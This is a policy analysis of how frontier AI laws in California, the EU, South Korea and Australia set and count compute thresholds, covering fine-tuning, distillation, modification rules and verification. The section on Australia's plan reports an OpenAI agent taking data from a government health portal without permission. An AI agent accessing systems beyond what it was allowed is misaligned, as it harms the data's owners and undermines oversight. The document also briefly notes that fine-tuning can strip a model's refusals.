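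In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI counts three states with laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI. The third is probably Illinois, with SB 315.

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal rules to override state AI laws, but no federal statute had done so by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such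 as Colorado's AI Act.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the President nor the Commission can override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. No court therefore tested the administration's theory there. The administration can use an executive order to start lawsuits and withhold some money, but SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

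Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. They introduced it in Congress in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of California's SB 53, so the bill's effect on California would depend heavily on whether "new" excludes laws already in force.

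On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a minimum standard that state laws could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were seven days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal one would replace California's 15 days. The comparison would be harder if a state demanded faster reports but defined incidents more narrowly, because someone would have to decide whether its law was stricter overall.

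The original version is now less likely to pass because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, also opposes a freeze on state laws. He told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA warned that states might define AI products differently and leave companies unsure which rules apply to them.

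### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper that the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should apply mainly on the basis of the company, covering developers that spend heavily on advanced AI whatever the properties of any particular model. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount as an illustration and say that a law could count only spending on compute.

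The first of their three main reasons is that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, for example, a law has to specify whether the repeated operations count twice. If two states count them differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Spending also needs definitions, but accountants and courts have more experience with those.

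The second reason is that some dangers don't come from a single large model. A company might hire a saboteur, quietly abolish its safety committee or let a spy steal a secret training method. It might also own a capable agent that knows little about pathogens and a weaker model that knows a great deal about them. The two could be fairly safe separately but dangerous when connected. A rule about individual models would miss the combination, especially if the weaker model were below the compute threshold.

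Third, developers change their models constantly, and a law that requires a report for each new model has to define "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything they are training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. They compare this with banking, where a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs change much less after manufacture, so regulators approve them one by one.

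SB 53's test begins with a model, but several of the law's duties concern the company's conduct, including its internal governance and treatment of employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture of model-based and company-based rules as a sensible intermediate step.

They also answer the objection that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. An artificial split would be obvious because so few developers spend this much, and banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes. SB 53 similarly adds up the revenue of affiliates.

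### A rich company and a small one

Suppose a supermarket chain has revenue of $40 billion, spends $30 million a year on AI and trains a model with 10^24 operations to answer customers' questions. A law based on revenue alone would wrongly treat the chain as a leading AI developer. SB 53 does not cover it, because the model used only a hundredth of the law's compute threshold. The $1 billion spending test doesn't cover it either.

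The result is different for an AI company that spends $4 billion a year on research and also trains a model that small. The spending test covers everything the company does, including the small model. Under SB 53, the company is a large frontier developer if it meets the revenue threshold and has trained another model with more than 10^26 operations, but its framework and release reports need to cover only models above that figure. If the small model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the spending test works better because it covers that model.

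Suppose a start-up with 40 employees and $30 million in revenue uses investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Chip rental might cost $140 million. Under SB 53, the start-up would have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The spending test would not cover it unless its other research costs were enormous. If the model can break into power companies' networks, the state would at least know about the company because of the compute threshold.

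Another small company might train a biological model with 5 × 10^23 operations for about $350,000. Neither SB 53 nor the spending test would cover the company. Executive Order 14110 would have required it to report the model if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading ones, might in future pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models outside the largest companies, and recommend investing heavily in the defences of critical infrastructure.

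California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so each condition excludes some developers. A law that applied to developers with either 10^26 operations or $1 billion in research spending would cover both the start-up and the $4 billion company. But it would also place the full set of duties on a firm of 40 people, which California wanted to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to give such firms a shorter list of essential duties, including security against theft and tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

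### The case for keeping the model as the test

One reason to keep basing the threshold on the model rather than the company is that people can steal, copy or misuse a model without its developer's involvement. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends compute thresholds on the grounds that compute tracks capability, is fairly easy to measure and spares small developers. That they spare small developers weakens the claim that only a company-based test can protect start-ups.

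Regulators can also use compute to decide when to act. A spending test would cover a company all year, but regulators could not tell from its budget that it was about to train a model ten times larger than its last one. They can track the scarce chips and energy that such a run needs, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, but this advantage shrinks as developers gain more capability by other means.

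The Center for Data Innovation would still base the rule on the model, but without a fixed threshold. It wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition over time. That definition would cover the start-up's hacking model and perhaps the biological one. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious drawback in this kind of trigger, which gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one brings legal duties. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a certain level of compute or spending to test for such capabilities, and using the results to decide which further duties apply.

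### Australia's plan

Australia has yet to choose between these tests. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate safety duties for all "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. It was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent took information from a government health statistics portal without permission. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

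Companies would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure during development and use, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to the ministers' statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A parliamentary committee has since recommended placing evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, similar to what the EU's AI Office is considering. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the committee's 46 recommendations do not themselves change the law.

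The plan does not yet set a threshold for compute, revenue or research spending. The government defines frontier AI only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which resembles South Korea's state-of-the-art condition without the accompanying compute figure. In *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman expects the government to settle the scope through consultation and drafting. In July, the government expected to introduce its AI standards legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

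## Fine-tuned and distilled models: whose compute counts

If Australia adopts a compute threshold, it will also have to decide which computation counts towards it. This is fairly easy when one company trains a model from scratch in a single run. But developers build many models from other models, and a company might spend $100,000 changing a model that somebody else spent tens of millions of dollars training. The law then needs a rule on whether the earlier computation counts.

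Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of 27 July 2026, refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training but does not define it. Recital 111 gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. The Commission set out more detailed counting rules in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

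### What the EU total includes

When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the pre-training and the fine-tuning both count. Heim and Koessler, who wanted to count only pre-training, pointed out that scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute, so there was little evidence for a threshold that added the two together. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the compute, and it took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. But they also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other post-training methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

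Counting fine-tuning does not solve that problem, because a method that uses 1% of the total compute adds only 1% to the count, however much it improves the model. But counting it does prevent a developer from moving ordinary training into a later stage that the law excludes.

Reinforcement learning can add much more. The model attempts a task many times, such as a mathematical problem, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and produces attempts totalling 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the attempts take

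2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the model on the best tenth of them would take the developer another 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations. With 9 × 10^24 for pre-training, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, while pre-training alone is below it.

The European Commission's guidelines have no separate rule for the compute used to generate these attempts, but it should count under the general rule because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. Developers can leave out the compute for training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts. A developer could therefore use much more compute to train a better reward model, and so get a better main model, without raising the total that counts.

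A developer must count the computation used to generate synthetic training data only if the data is private. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other data on the internet. That reason makes sense for a company that collects web pages written partly by other companies' chatbots, but much less for one that generated the data itself and can identify it. A developer with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, including 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data, could apparently report 9 × 10^24 if it were willing to publish the data and let competitors have it.

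In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "parent" model, which is usually larger. The student may learn from text the parent has written, or from the probabilities the parent assigns to each possible next token. Take a parent with 400 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters:

- Training the student takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP.
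- Generating the text takes 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the text is private, both count, and the student model's total is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to train the parent model does not count, which the European Commission repeated in answers to developers that were online in April 2026. The student's total would be more than ten times as high, about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, if the parent's training counted.

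The calculation is harder if the student's developer buys the text from another company. The guidelines make no exception for computation on somebody else's machines, so the buyer should count that computation, but it would have to guess the parent's size if it doesn't know it.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models, for example by averaging them. This takes almost no computation, but the developer must count the compute used to train all the models it combines. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a merged model a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same rule applies when a developer starts a training run from an existing model's parameters.

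Models that are merged often share a pre-training run, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count that run once or once for each model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 2 × 10^23 each and averages them. The total is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared run is counted once and 1.64 × 10^25 if it is counted twice. Counting it once is surely right, since the developer performed it only once.

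| Method | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests of the result |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on the attempts and, under the general rule, generating them | Training a separate reward model |
| Synthetic data | Generating private data, including discarded samples | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
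| Distillation | Training the student and generating private text with the parent | Training the parent |
| Merging | Training behind all the combined parameters | No specific exclusion |

The Commission therefore counts earlier training when the new model contains the old parameters, but leaves it out when the new model has only learned from the old model's output. Leaving it out is practical because the student's developer often cannot find out how much compute went into the parent. If the parent's training counted, any company that trained on text from the web might have to count a share of other companies' training compute. A student is also usually less capable than its parent.

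The drawback is that a good student model may come close to the leading models with a small fraction of the compute. The European Commission has told developers that it doesn't expect them to notify it of a model below 10^25 operations unless the Commission has designated the model. In practice, then, a very capable student below that threshold would come under the stricter duties only if the Commission designated it.

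These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. This probably excludes generating synthetic data, so a company may need two different figures for the same model.

### New versions of the same model

Developers often release several versions of a model a few months apart. The European Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the developer sells it under a new name. It chose this rule because nobody has yet found a good boundary between a small update and a new model.

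Under this rule, a model can cross the threshold after its release. The developer must keep monitoring its compute, so if a model started at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and a year of further training added 8 × 10^23, the developer would have to notify the Commission. The developer might object that recital 111 covers only activities intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", so training after release does not count. The Commission could reply that each new version has its own deployment. That reply is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that all the versions are one model.

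The same rule can delay enforcement, because models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If a company released a model in June 2025, improved it greatly with reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name in 2026, the August 2027 deadline could still apply. The European Commission accepts this possibility and adds that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

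The guidelines do not settle what happens when a company distils its own large model into a small one, though they cite distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If the small model counts as a version of the large one, it carries systemic risk because the large one does. If it counts as a separate model, its compute total excludes the large model's training, and it may fall below the threshold.

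There is no clear evidence that the European Commission has revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Their web page listed no later version in early May 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an end-of-July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the criteria it describes match those of 2025 and 18 July is the anniversary of the original publication.

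### Counting in South Korea and the United States

Eichen's account of South Korea's decree and guidelines does not break the compute total down into pre-training, synthetic data and the other components. That breakdown would matter to a developer that used, for example, 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The Commission's method would count both, giving a total of 1.05 × 10^26, which is above South Korea's threshold. Pre-training alone would fall below it.

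California's SB 53 counts operations from later fine-tuning toward its 10^26 threshold, which makes it closer to the Commission's approach than to Heim and Koessler's. The law is harder to apply to a small firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. If the firm's total includes the original developer's run, the firm has a frontier model and must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. If only the firm's own work counts, its total is one ten-thousandth of the threshold. A company's total may differ under New York's RAISE Act.

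SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations, while the EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations. The difference is small for now because most training uses floating-point numbers, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change. The European Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, even though operations on numbers with fewer digits take less time and energy.

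### The EU's one-third rule

When one company modifies another's model, the EU must decide which of them is responsible for the result. The downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The European Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is

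(5 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A modification that uses 10^24 FLOP, or 2% of the original model's compute, stays well below the threshold, while one that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40%, crosses it. At Heim and Koessler's low rental rate, the smaller modification costs about $700,000 and the larger one about $14 million, so the rule will affect few companies at present, though the Commission expects the number to grow.

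If the company exceeds the threshold and the original model carries systemic risk, the EU presumes that the new model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company's ordinary documentation need cover only the modification, such as the changes it made and the new training data.

The Commission measures a modification against the original model because retraining a large model takes more compute than retraining a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would treat the two differently. Under the 2025 consultation draft, modifiers would have taken on the systemic-risk duties at a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. According to Out-Law News, a legal news service, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification crossed that threshold. For the model in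 the example, the final rule's threshold is five times as high.

The Commission still uses a fixed threshold when the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP. A company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model would exceed it and become a provider. If the company knew the original figure, the same addition would be only 10% of it, well below the threshold based on the original model's compute.

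The modifier may have trouble finding out how much compute was used to train the original model. The European Commission lists what the original developer must tell companies that build on its model, including its architecture, number of parameters and kind of training data. Training compute is on a separate list of information for the AI Office. A modifier could estimate the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, but the first list doesn't require the developer to disclose the token count. The rule would be easier to follow if the original developer had to disclose its training compute to modifiers.

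The rule also leaves a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. That is 31% of the original compute, less than the one-third at which the indicative rule would make the company a provider. But the new model contains the old parameters, and its total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold. The original developer did not do the extra training, and the rule does not make the company responsible. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly.

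Several companies could also modify a model one after another. If four companies each added 25% of the original model's training compute, the final version would contain as much new training as the original, but no company would have crossed a one-third threshold. The guidelines have no rule for adding the modifications together.

Even a modification that costs a few hundred dollars can be dangerous, such as fine-tuning an open model so that it stops refusing requests to write malicious software. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risks. This suggests that the developer should consider smaller, predictable modifications, such as the removal of refusals, in its own risk assessment. But once the developer has published the model's parameters, it can do little to stop others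 from removing refusals.

Some companies fine-tune a model through the original developer's online service and never receive its parameters. In that case the original developer may count as the modifier, because the European Commission considers control over the parameters an important factor.

### South Korea's test of substantial modification

Eichen gives examples, from the official guidance, of substantial modifications that can make a downstream company responsible for South Korea's safety duty. The examples, some of which require no training, include fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks, changes to its architecture, its integration with a high-impact AI system, and changes to its surroundings that expand its use.

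His list also includes "retaining a significant portion (≥ 1/3) of parameters", where "retaining" is probably a misprint for "retraining". As written, the criterion makes little sense, because a company that changed nothing would meet it by retaining all the parameters. Only the ministry's Korean text can confirm the misprint.

If the criterion does concern retraining, it applies its one-third threshold to the number of parameters a company changes, while the EU applies its own to the amount of computation the company uses. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every parameter slightly in an afternoon. Other methods leave the original parameters unchanged and add a small set of new ones to train. Both approaches might teach a model to answer questions about tax law equally well, but only the first would retrain more than a third of the parameters.

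The table shows how both tests apply to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that also meets South Korea's conditions on technology and risk. The EU's threshold for this model is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Change by another company | EU one-third rule | South Korean test, as Eichen reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes every parameter with 10^23 FLOP | Below the line | Substantial, if the criterion means retraining |
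| Trains a small set of extra parameters for the same uses | Below the line | Probably not substantial |
| Builds the unchanged model into a hiring program | Below the line, because it involves no training | May be substantial, because hiring is a high-impact use |
| Adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP of general training | Above the line | Very probably substantial |

In the EU, the software firm has the duties for its hiring program, which is a high-risk system, but not for the model inside it. In South Korea, the firm might also have to manage the risks of a very large model that it can't retrain or inspect. That would undo much of the ministry's decision to place the safety duty on developers. The ministry could avoid this by making the firm responsible only for the risks its own changes create.

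### Who knows the true figure

Usually only the developer knows how much compute was used to train a model. In the EU, the developer reports its training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it made the estimate. The AI Office can also request technical documentation that includes the computing resources and energy used, but neither the report nor the documentation is public.

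Few companies publish enough for others to work it out. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods and how it divided its compute. They based part of their advice to the Commission on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

Outsiders can estimate total compute from the model or from the hardware, but small uncertainties in the inputs multiply. If an analyst's parameter and token counts could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true total behind an estimate of 2 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25. Private synthetic data and reinforcement learning widen the range further, because neither has to affect the finished model's size.

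A regulator could use the developer's records to narrow the range. The model file shows the number of parameters, and training logs show how many tokens the developer used. Bills from a cloud company show how many chips it rented and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the developer claimed that this run took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its chips would have achieved about 6% of their peak speed instead of the 40% assumed in the earlier example. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as repeated breakdowns, but an inspector would want the developer to explain it.

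The two methods use different records, so a developer that falsified its figure would have to make its logs match invoices held by another company. A developer that owns its data centre has more control over the evidence. In that case, the AI Office could compare the reported figure with the centre's electricity use, though this would not show which model the electricity was used to train.

The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to check. A developer may have generated the data over several years, on the same chips it used to answer customers' questions, and deleted the samples it did not want. It can count the discarded samples accurately only if it recorded how many it made.

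A regulator also needs to find training runs that nobody has declared. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Monitoring could reveal that a company had used 50,000 chips for two months without reporting a model, but the company might have used them to serve customers or run experiments that failed. An employee could explain what the chips were used for. Neither method would reliably catch a company that spread its work over many small clusters in different countries.

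### Error near a threshold

With the 30% error that the Commission accepts, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. A developer can therefore honestly but wrongly report that it is below the threshold, unless its estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24.

A developer also has a reason to choose the lower of two plausible estimates. The European Commission requires developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which makes such a choice easier to detect. The Commission could also require notification whenever the upper end of a developer's estimated range exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That would add some unnecessary notifications, but a developer with a weak model could still contest the classification.

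For most models, an error of this size doesn't change whether they cross the threshold. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP is far above the EU's threshold even with a 30% error. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because training compute was growing so fast. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 30% difference amounts to little more than two months of growth.

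The one-third rule is more sensitive to estimation error because it compares two uncertain figures. Suppose a modifier estimates that it used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on a model trained with 5 × 10^25. The ratio is 30%, just below one-third. If each estimate could be wrong by 30% in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. The modifier would need much better figures to know whether it had become a provider, and the original developer may be the only company that has them.

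## GPT-5 and DeepSeek: when compute stops tracking capability

Laws use training compute to estimate a model's capability because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, but two cases from 2025 are exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its weaker GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's R1 reasoned about as well as a leading OpenAI model of the time, although DeepSeek trained it with less than half the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

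### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. The argument is mainly about a change in how developers train models.

Until about September 2024, developers of language models typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods can match an ordinary model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a developer that spent the same $2 million on the new methods could match its performance with $20 million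 of pre-training, for a total of $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because larger ones take more time and more experiments to post-train, and it was under pressure from competitors. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

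Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The estimate also counts only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A larger model may also have generated some of GPT-5's training data. The EU would count the compute used to generate private data, and including it might change Epoch AI's comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the judgement about GPT-5, but only as "likely".

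The difference in capability is clearer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by slightly more than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. The GPT-5 score is for its "high" setting, in which the model does more computation before answering, so some of its lead comes from inference compute.

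A tenfold reduction in training compute could determine whether a law covers a model. At Epoch AI's projected 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 is above both the Korean and the EU thresholds. An equally capable model trained with a tenth of that compute would be above the EU threshold but well below South Korea's. This example is not an estimate for GPT-5, whose true figure could be above or below 10^26 FLOP.

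### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published much more about its models. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), so its pre-training compute was about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, but the chips never perform most of them.

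The calculation from the hardware gives a similar answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 180,000 chip-hours of training per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million chip-hours in all. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For the chips to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each would have had to average 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a believable rate at about a third of the H100 generation's rough peak of 10^15. Both calculations use DeepSeek's own figures, so their agreement shows only that those figures are consistent with each other.

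In DeepSeek's tests, the pre-trained V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and programming. Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than 11 times as much as V3.

DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for R1, released in January 2025. R1 is the same size as V3 but had much more reinforcement learning. One estimate puts post-training at 20% of R1's total compute, which would make the total about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLMs4All* rates R1's reasoning on a par with OpenAI's o1. A commenter in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* calculates that a later version of R1 and another Chinese model, Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5.

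### Models since then

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be a temporary exception. Post-training once made up only 1% of the total, but by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. In the $22 million example, one tenfold increase would bring post-training to $20 million, as much as pre-training. A second would bring the total to $220 million, more than GPT-4.5 cost in the same example. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

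OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the release alone doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Most leading models of 2026 lack published figures, so it is hard to tell whether they resemble GPT-5 or have returned to the older pattern.

The broader evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, but these models are not always the most capable. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its competitors. Epoch AI's later newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* still reported that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 was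 an unusually visible example of this existing pattern.

### Better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If a new method reaches a given benchmark score with 10^24 FLOP and the old one needed 4 × 10^24, the gain is fourfold.

Some gains come from the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parameters. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though the researchers trained no models near that size. Most of the gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing the number of parameters with the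 amount of data.

Better data may matter even more. Developers now filter web pages heavily, pay experts to write examples and train models on text from other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent's performance on language tests with about 3% of the parent's training compute. Distillation can let a small developer benefit from a large one's work, and the EU's counting rules exclude the parent's training compute from the distilled model's total.

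The source of the gains affects how soon a model below a threshold can rival one above it. If a method helps more at larger scales, a company training with 10^26 FLOP gains more from it than one training with 10^23, and the smaller company stays behind. If most of the gain comes from data, the smaller company can catch up much faster. According to the newsletter, both probably matter, but neither fully explains the measured gains.

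Reinforcement learning also breaks the link between compute and capability, because a small amount of it can make a model much more capable. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" ones pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. R1 is evidence against this, at least for reasoning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 scored 2.28 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. If R1 matched o1, it probably outscored GPT-4.5 on these tests with about a ninetieth of GPT-4.5's projected compute. The comparison is rough, because many of the tests involve mathematics and reasoning, and GPT-4.5 may well have known more facts.

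In Heim and Koessler's defence, they were comparing models that could all use the same post-training methods. Once every developer has adopted reinforcement learning, the companies with the most compute may lead again. Until then, a smaller model can be ahead for months, and a law has to work during that period too.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, partly because they measure different things. An often-cited figure of about three times a year comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.)

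Ho and colleagues arrive at about six times. They assume that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of

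e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no gain) to 50. The analysis excludes distilled models, which would probably have shown faster gains.

MIRI itself estimates that the compute needed to reach a capability some model already has fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This measure of "catch-up" progress includes gains from post-training. MIRI drew a line through the models that reached a given level with the least compute at each date. Such lines often depend on a handful of models, and Epoch AI mentions one that implies a 30,000-fold gain a year. A commenter in the forum discussion *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* accepts 16- to 26-fold gains on benchmark scores as reasonable but thinks real catch-up progress is slower. Developers can tune a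 model to benchmarks without making it equally good at other work.

The table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today.

| Yearly gain | What the estimate covers | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Leading models on many benchmarks, without distilled ones | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
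| 16 times | Catch-up with post-training, 2023–2025, low estimate | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | Catch-up with post-training, 2023–2025, high estimate | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

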